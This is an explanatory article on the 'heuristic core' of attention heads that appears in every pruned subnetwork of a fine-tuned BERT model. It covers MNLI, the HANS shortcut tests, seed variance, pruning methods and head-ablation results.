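# The heuristic core: attention heads shared by BERT subnetworks that generalize differently

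## Models with equal test scores that generalize differently, 2019 to 2023

The heuristic core is a small set of attention heads, which are components of the language model BERT. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) cut reduced versions from one trained copy of BERT and found these heads in every version, including those that failed on sentences built to defeat shallow rules. The finding bears on why models with equal test scores can generalize differently. A set of training examples usually fits more than one rule, so two models can learn different rules from it, score the same on an ordinary test, and differ only on examples where the rules give different answers. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers documented this in detail for BERT on one language task, and an experiment on a far smaller network suggested an explanation.

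The task is natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the truth of the premise guarantees the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral otherwise. The usual English dataset is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). It contains 433,000 pairs. They took premises from ten kinds of text, including telephone transcripts, travel guides and fiction, and asked crowd workers to write three hypotheses for each: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. The premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" are labeled neutral. A premise saying that the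 Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 entails the hypothesis that the controller got one, and nearly every word of that hypothesis also appears in the premise.

About 393,000 of the pairs are used for training. The in-domain score is accuracy on held-out pairs from the same genres. Out-of-domain test data come from a different procedure, here one designed to reveal which rule a model follows.

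### What BERT consists of

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their network, BERT, in two stages. During pre-training, it learned from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. During fine-tuning, a researcher adds a small classifier with random starting weights on top of the network and continues training on labelled examples, which changes every weight in the model. For MNLI, the premise and hypothesis enter as one sequence with a separator between them, and the classifier predicts the answer from the network's output at a special marker at the front. The smaller version, BERT-base, scored 84.6% on MNLI.

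Inside the network each word, or piece of a word, has a vector of numbers that twelve successive layers update. Every layer holds twelve attention heads, 144 in all, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The heads move information between positions. As Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, set out, a head turns the vector at each position *i* into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then computes

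αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)  and  oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The weight αᵢⱼ determines how much of the value at position *j* goes into the head's output at position *i*. For each position *i*, the weights sum to 1. The MLP then works on each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares heads to routers and describes MLP layers as processing what the heads bring in.

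Many attention heads have functions simple enough to describe. Clark and colleagues found four heads in pre-trained BERT that put more than half their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next token. Another head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, but no single head did well at grammar as a whole. In the middle layers, over half of all attention went to the separator token, which they interpreted as having no effect when a head's function did not apply.

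### Three shallow rules

A model can score well on MNLI without using grammar. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) proposed three heuristics, shallow rules that give the right label on most of the training pairs they cover.

The lexical overlap heuristic treats a premise as entailing any hypothesis made of its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor", which reverses who paid whom. The subsequence heuristic accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the run "the actor danced", but the doctor danced. The constituent heuristic accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" appears to entail "The artist slept", although the "if" leaves that open. Each heuristic is a special case of the one before it, because every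 constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence consists of words from the premise.

MNLI does little to discourage models from using these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can fit those and keep the heuristic by learning a second shallow rule about the word "not".

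The test set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) has 30 subcases, each with 1,000 template-generated sentence pairs. The heuristics give the right answer in half the subcases and the wrong answer in the other half. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment", so random guessing scores 50%. A BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI was almost always right when the correct answer was entailment, but scored far below chance when it was non-entailment. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, where, for example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". Linguists new to the dataset averaged 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored 76%, but they did equally well on both labels, so the heuristics probably do not explain their mistakes.

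BERT performed very well on HANS when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data. This suggests that its earlier poor performance was mainly due to MNLI, which a model can fit almost equally well by using grammar or by matching words.

### A hundred runs of the same training

One fine-tuned model is not enough to show how BERT usually generalizes, so McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Each run started from the same pre-trained weights and lasted three epochs, or passes through the data. The runs differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples, both set by the run's random seed.

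| Test (correct answer on the HANS rows: non-entailment) | Lowest model | Highest model | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-domain | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject-object swap | 0.0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| Preposition ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Clause under "if" or "unless" | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| Clause under a verb such as "said" | 2% | 42% | 17% |
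| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The spread did not show up in the in-domain results. Of 9,815 MNLI test pairs, all hundred models got 6,526 right and all hundred got 526 wrong. Every model scored at least 93% on the lexical overlap pairs where "entailment" was the correct label, so the better models were not simply more reluctant to give that answer. Still, 66% on subject-object swap is a modest result when chance is 50%, and every model failed on passives. The models ranged from those that always applied the heuristic to those that sometimes overrode it, and none had mastered the grammar.

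McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can end at many equally good settings of a model's weights. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on the same models. The paper compared pairs of trained models, with weights θ_A and θ_B, by tracking the loss (a measure of error) along the straight line αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B as α goes from 0 to 1. If the loss rises and then falls along the line, a barrier separates the two models. Juneja and colleagues took the five best and the five worst models on the lexical overlap part of HANS and measured their loss on ordinary MNLI data. The loss stayed low along lines between models in the same group, but lines from one group to the other crossed a barrier.

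Clustering the models by the height of such barriers gave two basins. Models in the smaller one treated sentences as unordered bags of words. Those in the larger one were sensitive to syntax but tended towards the constituent heuristic, so even the "generalizing" models relied partly on a shortcut. Although the hundred models' MNLI scores are close, Juneja and colleagues found that in-domain accuracy differed significantly between the two clusters.

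Heuristic and generalizing models seem to build the same features first and use them differently near the end of the network. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Joins at an early layer hardly reduced accuracy on MNLI, whichever groups the two models came from. Past about three quarters of the depth, joins between a heuristic and a generalizing model lowered accuracy considerably, while joins within a group still had almost no effect. Because the study compared separate models, it leaves open whether a single model contains more than one solution.

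Later models other than BERT are also sensitive to the seed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model to 460 hours of recordings, using six seeds and identical starting weights. On held-out recordings from the same source, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different speech collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the same-source recordings did worst. For an eight-billion-parameter version trained with three seeds, the largest differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points, respectively.

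Larger models may agree more across random seeds in some settings. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Predictions from different seeds diverged early on, then slowly converged again in the larger models but never in the smallest. The comparison used mostly ordinary text, though, where the BERT models also agreed.

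### Late generalization and the competition account

The hundred BERT models were fine-tuned for only three epochs, which may have been too few for their HANS accuracy to level off. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned for twenty epochs and found that HANS accuracy kept rising until about epoch 10, although MNLI accuracy levelled off around epoch 3.

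Tu and colleagues base their explanation on rare training examples. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, more than the 261 in the earlier count but under 0.2% of the training set. The loss on high-overlap non-entailment examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss. When they removed such examples from training, starting with those that had the highest overlap, HANS accuracy fell, eventually to near chance for most pre-trained models. Removing equal numbers of random examples did not cause a comparable drop.

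Some of the spread among the hundred models could therefore come from stopping training while their scores were still slowly rising, but probably not all of it. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base for up to twenty epochs, and its HANS scores still had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five seeds. Juneja and colleagues followed models through fine-tuning on a related task, recognizing duplicate questions. Models near the border between clusters sometimes moved to the generalizing side, while those near the centre of a cluster moved deeper into it.

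Small networks can also generalize long after fitting their training data, a delay known as grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small algorithmic datasets. Accuracy on unseen examples rose from chance to perfect, in some cases long after the networks had overfitted the training set.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked at what changes inside a network when this happens. They used a task called sparse parity, in which the input is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The positions of those three are the same in every example, and the network has to discover them. If the three numbers are +1, −1 and −1, the label is +1, whatever the other 37 are. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

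At intervals during training they deleted neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, and recorded how few could remain with every prediction unchanged. Early on it took a large part of the network. Around the moment when test accuracy jumped to 100%, the number fell by orders of magnitude, ending at 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two. Those sizes are suggestive. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can check one combination each, and Merrill and colleagues worked out a more economical design with six. (A design with four also exists, but none of the runs arrived at it.)

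The weights of the surviving neurons had grown rapidly just before the jump, while those of the other neurons decayed. Afterwards, the small group alone reproduced the network's predictions, and the remaining neurons matched them less and less well. Merrill and colleagues concluded that a dense subnetwork, which fits the training data but generalizes poorly, had competed with a largely separate sparse one, which computes the real rule and eventually takes over.

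*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) lists this account of grokking alongside competing ones, including one that treats grokking as a late shift in how a network learns features, and concludes that no unified explanation exists yet. The analogy with BERT is also loose. A network that has not yet grokked sparse parity performs at chance on new examples, whereas BERT at epoch 3 already handles new MNLI pairs well and fails only on a special kind. BERT also has those few hundred counterexamples to learn from, and slow learning from rare cases might cause the delay without any competition between subnetworks.

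The competition account can be tested inside a single model. Bhaskar and colleagues drew two predictions from it. First, the model should divide into largely disjoint subnetworks, so that the attention heads behind the heuristic behaviour are mostly different from those behind the generalizing behaviour. Second, the model's effective size should shrink as it generalizes, as it did in the parity network, because a sparse solution displaces a dense one. Effective size is the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a chosen dataset comes within 3 points of the full model's. Their experiments on BERT supported neither prediction.

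## One BERT model pruned into many subnetworks, March 2024

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT-base model on MNLI for five epochs, then looked for smaller networks inside it. The full model scored 83.3% on MNLI. On HANS, it scored 86.7% on subject-object swaps, more than any of the hundred models that McCoy and colleagues had trained for three epochs. It scored only 33.0% on Embed-If (a clause under "if" or "unless") and 33.4% on Embed-Verb (a clause under a verb such as "believed"), two subcases of the constituent heuristic. A model that always follows the heuristics scores 0% on these three HANS subcases.

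A subnetwork here means the full model with some attention heads or whole MLP layers switched off. BERT-base has 156 heads and MLP layers in total, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible subnetworks. That is too many to try, so the experiment depends on how the search works.

### The pruning procedure

Bhaskar and colleagues froze the model's weights after fine-tuning and gave each attention head and each MLP layer a mask value of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). They replaced each removed component's output with its average over the training data, a technique called mean ablation. Setting a head's output to zero would disturb later layers more than losing the head's information would, because those layers have adapted to what the head usually contributes.

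Gradient descent cannot set such switches directly, because it works by small changes and a switch has none. The way around this comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. During the search each mask value *z* is a random draw from what they call a hard concrete distribution. With *u* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β),  z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

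The stretching and clipping in the second formula make *z* exactly 0 when *s* is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when *s* is above 11/12. In between, *z* varies smoothly with *s*, which provides a gradient for gradient descent. The search adjusts one number per component, log α. Raising it makes *z* more likely to be 1.

Two terms make up the loss. One is the KL divergence between the label probabilities of the full model and those of the subnetwork, which is zero when they agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The correct labels play no part in it, so the search rewards imitation of the full model, mistakes included. The other term holds the subnetwork to a chosen sparsity, the share of components switched off. For a target *T* and a current sparsity *c* it is

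λ₁(c − T) + λ₂(c − T)².

Following the method of Lagrange multipliers, training adjusts the masks to lower the total loss and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. The penalty keeps changing until the gap between actual and target sparsity closes. The target rises gradually. For a final sparsity of 50%, it rose for 9,000 of the 9,300 steps. At the end, a threshold turns every mask value into 0 or 1. The procedure became unstable when the learning rate was off by a factor of three.

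Most of this recipe comes from *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (Xia, Zhong and Chen, 2022). Xia and colleagues wanted faster models, so they also trained the remaining weights. Bhaskar and colleagues skipped that step because a retrained subnetwork can acquire behaviour that the full model never had.

They used structured pruning, which removes whole heads and layers, for a related reason. Masks on individual weights are flexible enough to create new behaviour without any retraining. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that pruning a larger random transformer can approximate any transformer. A subnetwork found with that much freedom may reveal little about the model it came from. Whole heads can also be compared across subnetworks.

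Bhaskar and colleagues ran the search with twelve random seeds at each main sparsity level. The seeds affected only the pruning. All the subnetworks for a task came from the same fine-tuned weights, so their differences cannot come from separate training runs, as they could among McCoy and colleagues' hundred models.

### Equal on MNLI, unequal on HANS

Every run kept all 12 MLP layers, although the search was free to remove them. At 50% sparsity the subnetworks therefore differ only in which heads they keep, about 65 of the 144. Their MNLI accuracies all lie within 3 points of the full model's. On Embed-If they range from 4.1% to 50.2%. They also differ in what they get right, as two of the twelve show:

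| | Subject-object swap | Embed-If |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Subnetwork 5 does better on the constituent subcases and subnetwork 8 on those that test lexical overlap. Subnetwork 2 does well on Embed-If but poorly on Embed-Verb, even though the two subcases are closely related.

Subnetwork 5 beats the full model on Embed-If by 17 points, which should not happen if pruning only removes abilities. Some of the removed heads must have been pushing the full model towards "entailment" on these sentences. This doesn't necessarily mean that subnetwork 5 understands "if" better, because a subnetwork that predicted "non-entailment" more often in general would also gain here. However, the 50% subnetworks stay close to the full model on the HANS subcases where "entailment" is correct, so a general bias of this kind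 is unlikely.

At 70% sparsity, virtually every subnetwork fails on almost every subcase where the heuristics give the wrong answer. MNLI accuracy also falls to between 74% and 76%, below the full model's, so the evidence that models with equal in-domain scores can generalize differently comes from the 50% subnetworks. Generalization declines fairly smoothly between 50% and 70% sparsity. No subnetwork sparser than 30% generalizes as well as the full model.

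Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment on QQP (Quora Question Pairs), a task in which a model decides whether two questions have the same meaning. For the out-of-domain test, they used the 8,696 non-equivalent pairs in PAWS-QQP, such as "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?". The full model scored 91.2% on QQP but only 14.8% on these pairs, so it had little generalization to lose. The subnetworks showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. At 30% sparsity, their QQP scores were similar but their PAWS-QQP scores varied, and at 60% they failed almost completely on PAWS-QQP.

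RoBERTa, a BERT variant with different pre-training, is a clearer example because the full model generalizes much better. Its twelve subnetworks at 50% sparsity scored between 84.1% and 85.8% on MNLI, against 87.5% for the full model. On subject-object swaps they ranged from 46.0% to 87.0% (full model 99.4%), and on Embed-If from 45.6% to 79.8% (full model 83.1%).

GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, fits the pattern less well. The full model scored 47.4% on Embed-If. The subnetworks' average rose from 26.9% at 40% sparsity to 33.9% at 60%, but the averages fell on two subcases where "entailment" is correct. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has also learned shallow rules for spotting contradictions, and that these rules remain after heavy pruning.

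The loss of generalization also depends on what the search can remove and what it optimizes for. In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) masked individual weights of a fine-tuned BERT, likewise keeping the model frozen. With the ordinary training loss, their subnetworks did slightly better on HANS than the full model. When they used HANS-style training examples to guide the masks, subnetworks at 20% to 70% sparsity reached nearly 100% on HANS and stayed close to the full model on MNLI. They also found masks with very high HANS accuracy in a BERT that had not been fine-tuned, which suggests that choosing weights one by one is itself a form of training. The finding that sparser BERT subnetworks generalize worse is compatible with these results, but they limit it to the removal of whole heads by a search that rewards imitation on ordinary data.

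### Nine heads in every subnetwork

Subnetworks that behave differently share many heads, whereas on the competition account they should share few. Bhaskar and colleagues counted how many subnetworks kept each head at 50% and 70% sparsity. Eighteen heads are in all twelve of the 50% subnetworks. Nine of those, called the heuristic core, are also in all twelve of the 70% subnetworks, which hardly generalize at all. Thirty-two heads are in none of the 24 subnetworks. The rank correlation between a head's frequency at 50% and its frequency at 70% is 0.82. For QQP, the correlation is 0.74 and eight heads are in every subnetwork.

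To show that this is no accident, the paper compares it with random choice. If each 70% subnetwork kept a random 30% of the heads, any given head would be in all twelve with probability 0.3¹², and the expected number of shared heads would be

144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.000077.

The expected overlap under random choice is actually even lower, about 0.000006. Pruning never removes the MLP layers, so a 70% subnetwork keeps only about 35 heads, or 24% of them.

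Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because all the runs search the same model for a good imitation of the same predictions. If a few heads matter a great deal to those predictions, every effective search will keep them, so we should expect some overlap under almost any account of how the model works. The stronger evidence against competition is that a subnetwork with 50% on Embed-If and one with nearly 0% share the same nine heads, which the competition account doesn't explain. Even so, all twelve searches looked for the best imitation, and none was designed to find alternatives. A harder test would penalize any head that an earlier subnetwork had used and see whether accurate subnetworks remain.

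Agreement between the surviving heads when the fine-tuning itself varies is a more informative baseline than chance. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned BERT with five seeds on each of nine tasks, including MNLI, and removed the least important heads and MLP layers for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. Agreement on which heads survived was low, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance, so the method could have dropped any of them with about the same loss of performance.

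Prasanna and colleagues also assembled smaller subnetworks from only the heads and MLP layers that survived pruning under all five seeds. For most tasks, these subnetworks held 10% to 26% of the model's weights but lost only about 10 points on average. Different fine-tuning runs therefore also seem to share a small set of components that account for most of the in-domain performance, alongside many interchangeable ones. However, Prasanna and colleagues used a different pruning method from Bhaskar and colleagues and did not test these subnetworks on HANS, so it is still unknown whether the same nine heads would form the core of a second BERT fine-tuned on MNLI.

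Bhaskar and colleagues also pruned the checkpoint saved just before HANS accuracy began to rise and found the same nine heads in its subnetworks. This is stronger evidence against competition than the overlap at the end of training. BERT keeps using its early heads, unlike the parity network that Merrill and colleagues studied, where the early neurons died out.

### Effective size during training

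Under the competition account, effective size should also shrink. To measure it, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned successive checkpoints to sparsities in steps of 5%, averaged the accuracies over three seeds, and took the sparsest subnetwork that matched the checkpoint's accuracy. Effective size stayed roughly flat throughout training when measured on MNLI, but when measured on the HANS subcases or an equal mix of HANS and MNLI, it rose steeply as the model began to generalize. It also rose in the experiments with QQP, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

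Part of this rise follows from the definition. If an early checkpoint scores 1% on subject-object swaps, any subnetwork within 3 points (0% to 4%) counts as a match, including a very sparse one that always follows the heuristic. Once the full model scores 86.7%, a matching subnetwork needs at least 83.7%. The measure therefore starts low on this data and could not fall much further.

Merrill and colleagues used a stricter measure, which required every prediction to stay the same. Before a parity network generalizes, its answers on unseen inputs are an irregular mixture of right and wrong, and reproducing each of them takes many neurons. The same network would count as tiny under the accuracy-based measure, because a subnetwork that always answers +1 also scores about 50%. Size therefore fell in one study and rose in the other partly because the two studies measured it differently. The stricter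 measure would not have changed much for BERT, however, because before BERT generalizes, it labels nearly all the adversarial HANS pairs "entailment", and a small subnetwork can match that pair by pair.

The definition does not explain the curve's final height. If BERT had found a compact solution, as the parity network did, a sparse subnetwork would have matched the full model on HANS at the end of training, but none sparser than 30% did. This result gives only an upper limit on the size of the part that generalizes, because the search rewards imitating the full model on ordinary data, where dropping a head that matters for a few hundred counterexamples has little effect. A search that rewarded HANS accuracy might find a smaller subnetwork.

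The flat MNLI curve, although less striking, may be the best evidence that a sparse solution did not displace a dense one in BERT. MNLI accuracy is high from early on, so no trivial subnetwork can match it. Merrill and colleagues point out that the drop in their parity network's effective size is visible from the training data alone. A similar displacement in BERT should have lowered its effective size on MNLI in the same way.

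### Testing pruned models

Developers prune language models to reduce the compute needed to run them, and they usually judge the result by its accuracy on standard benchmarks. The twelve 50% subnetworks have similar accuracy on those benchmarks, so a developer who checked nothing else would not know whether the one they deployed scored 4% or 50% on sentences with "if".

Other ways of simplifying a model carry the same risk. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, using 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They compressed the query and key vectors that determine where a head attends. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. It made considerably more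 errors on unfamiliar patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly.

A different simplification, which gave all of a head's attention to its highest-scoring position, did slightly better than the original on nesting deeper than in training and matched it everywhere else. So a simplified model can generalize better than its original as well as worse, as subnetwork 5 did on Embed-If. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features a model represents most strongly and may lose weaker ones that matter only in unusual cases. That would fit BERT, which has few MNLI examples to teach it the exceptions to its heuristics.

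More recent work also suggests that pruning can either hurt or help a model when its inputs change. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) warns that accuracy checks can miss damage to specific components, which surfaces only after such a change. *TAPIOCA* (2026) studies cases where removing layers chosen for a task improves performance on the changed inputs. A developer therefore has to test which effect pruning has.

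One out-of-domain test is probably not enough to judge how well a model generalizes. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on small samples of MNLI or of SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions. They tracked each model's accuracy on seven out-of-domain test sets, including HANS and PAWS. Because models that do well in-domain tend to do well elsewhere, the researchers subtracted the score predicted by in-domain accuracy from each out-of-domain score, then correlated the remainders between tests. The correlation was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where chance is 50%.

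Some of this inconsistency may be noise. With 128 training examples, the models' average HANS scores were between 51% and 67%, not far above chance, so there was little generalization to correlate. But the BERT subnetworks' rankings are similarly inconsistent within HANS. Subnetwork 8 does better than subnetwork 5 on subject-object swaps but worse on Embed-If, so a developer who used only one of these tests could choose either subnetwork, depending on the test.

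## What the shared heads compute and what their removal does

Five of the nine heads in the heuristic core are in layers 2 to 4 of BERT, counting from 0, and the other four are in layers 8 to 10. Bhaskar and colleagues found that four of the nine attend mainly between words that occur in both sentences. Given "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", such a head attends between the two occurrences of "doctor" and between the two of "president". Other heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or the next word. The upper-layer heads are harder to describe, but they often attend to the separator token, perhaps to collect information from the whole sequence.

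These patterns suggest that the heads compute simple features, such as which words the sentences share. Attention patterns are only weak evidence of function, though, because they show which positions a head draws on but not what it takes from them or whether later layers use it. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) compared the output vectors of heads in pre-trained BERT. In the last layers, nearly all heads attend to the same punctuation marks, yet their outputs differ. One head in the final layer produces similar outputs for identical words anywhere in the text, while the others mostly connect words that are close together.

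A head's attention pattern can also look more specific than it is. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) searched pre-trained GPT-2 small for heads that detect repeated words. Head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) seemed to be one, since repeated words attended to their first occurrence 51 times as strongly as other words attended to an arbitrary earlier position. Balogh then held the text length constant and tested words that had not appeared before. The head still attended to the earlier text every time, as ordinary heads did, so Balogh reclassified it as one that attends to earlier text in general. Bhaskar and colleagues report no comparable control for the BERT heads.

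A head's attention pattern also doesn't show how much the head matters. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested 17 language models on sequences such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. Removing the heads that attend to the odd symbol out did less damage than removing random heads. Removing heads that attend to repeated symbols lowered scores by up to 11 points more than random removal, and removing heads chosen for their effect on the answer lowered them by up to 43 points more. Attention patterns can also fail to reveal a head that matters. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, none of six attention measures picked out a head that removal tests showed to be influential.

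### Removing core heads from the full model

Bhaskar and colleagues therefore switched off each core head in the full fine-tuned model, again by mean ablation, and retested it. They also switched off three of the lower-layer heads together. The table gives accuracy in percent. The correct answer in all four HANS columns is "non-entailment".

| Removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Preposition | Embed-If | Embed-Verb |
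|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| 2.3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| 2.5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| 3.7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| 3.11 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
| 4.0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| 8.2 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 31.6 | 27.5 |
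| 8.11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| 9.9 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
| 10.10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing head 4.0 cuts accuracy on subject-object swaps by almost half but barely changes MNLI accuracy. With all three heads removed, the model gets 3.6% of the swaps right. It labels the other 96.4% "entailment", following the lexical overlap heuristic almost perfectly.

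That is odd if these heads drive the heuristic. Bhaskar and colleagues think that at least heads 2.5 and 4.0 extract word overlap, so removing them should have made the model less inclined to answer "entailment" when the words match. A likely explanation is that the heuristic only requires detecting that the hypothesis contains no new words, which the rest of the network can still do. To recognize a swap, the model must also know which word in one sentence corresponds to which word in the other before it can compare their roles. On this reading, the lower heads match words up, and the name "heuristic core" understates their role.

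The subnetworks at 70% sparsity contain all nine core heads but still fail on swaps, so matching alone is not enough. Generalization also needs some heads outside the core, and Bhaskar and colleagues infer that these build on what the core computes. The order of the layers makes this plausible. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), describes the same pattern elsewhere: removing early heads disrupts the later heads that depend on them, while removing late heads has more local effects.

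*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) traced such a dependence directly for one task, in which pre-trained GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some early heads attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on the position of the repeated name. Later heads use this information to steer the last group of heads away from "John", and the last group copies "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues established these links by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different sentence, but only along the routes to chosen later components.

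Bhaskar and colleagues did not trace connections in this way. They would have seen the same results from removing heads if the outside heads worked independently of the core and the last layers combined their outputs. Dependence is the more natural interpretation for heads as early as layers 2 to 4, but the experiment does not establish it.

The upper-layer core heads behave differently from the lower ones. Removing 8.11 or 10.10 reduces MNLI accuracy more than removing any other single head, by 2.3 and 1.8 points respectively, but also gives the largest gains on Embed-If, 4.6 and 8.1 points. These two heads seem to push the model towards "entailment" in a way that helps on ordinary data but causes errors on clauses under "if". Of the core heads, they probably best fit the description "heuristic".

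### Whether the effects add up

Bhaskar and colleagues call the drops superadditive, meaning that removing several heads together costs more than the sum of removing each alone. The numbers for heads 2.5, 3.7 and 4.0 bear this out only in part:

| Test | Sum of the three single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 75.8 | 83.1 |
| Preposition | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| Embed-If | 21.1 | 12.9 |
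| Embed-Verb | 40.9 | 28.7 |
| MNLI | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The excess on swaps is modest. The 2.5 points on the preposition subcase could be chance, since each subcase has only 1,000 sentence pairs. The full model scores 33.4% on Embed-Verb, so a joint drop of 40.9 points was impossible.

On Embed-If, the model still scores 20.1% after the joint removal, so a lack of room to fall further does not explain why the joint drop is smaller than the sum of the separate drops. Removing 4.0 alone leaves 21.2%, so also removing 2.5 and 3.7 makes almost no further difference. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a particle-physics model, interprets such shortfalls as a sign that heads duplicate each other's work. Another possibility is that 2.5 and 3.7, which come before 4.0, affect sentences with "if" mainly by feeding 4.0, in which case removing them would make little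 difference once 4.0 is gone. On swaps, these two heads must also act by some other route, since the model still scores 45.4% without 4.0 but only 3.6% without all three.

The clearest superadditive effect is on MNLI, where the single removals don't lower overall performance but the joint removal lowers it by 2.9 points. This looks like mutual backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured something similar in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Removing the three main name-copying heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. Removing all eleven heads, including the backups, reduced it by 1.30, while the eleven single effects add up to only 0.67. Backup may also explain why pruning always keeps heads that the full model can lose one at a time without harm on MNLI, since a sparse subnetwork has few substitutes left.

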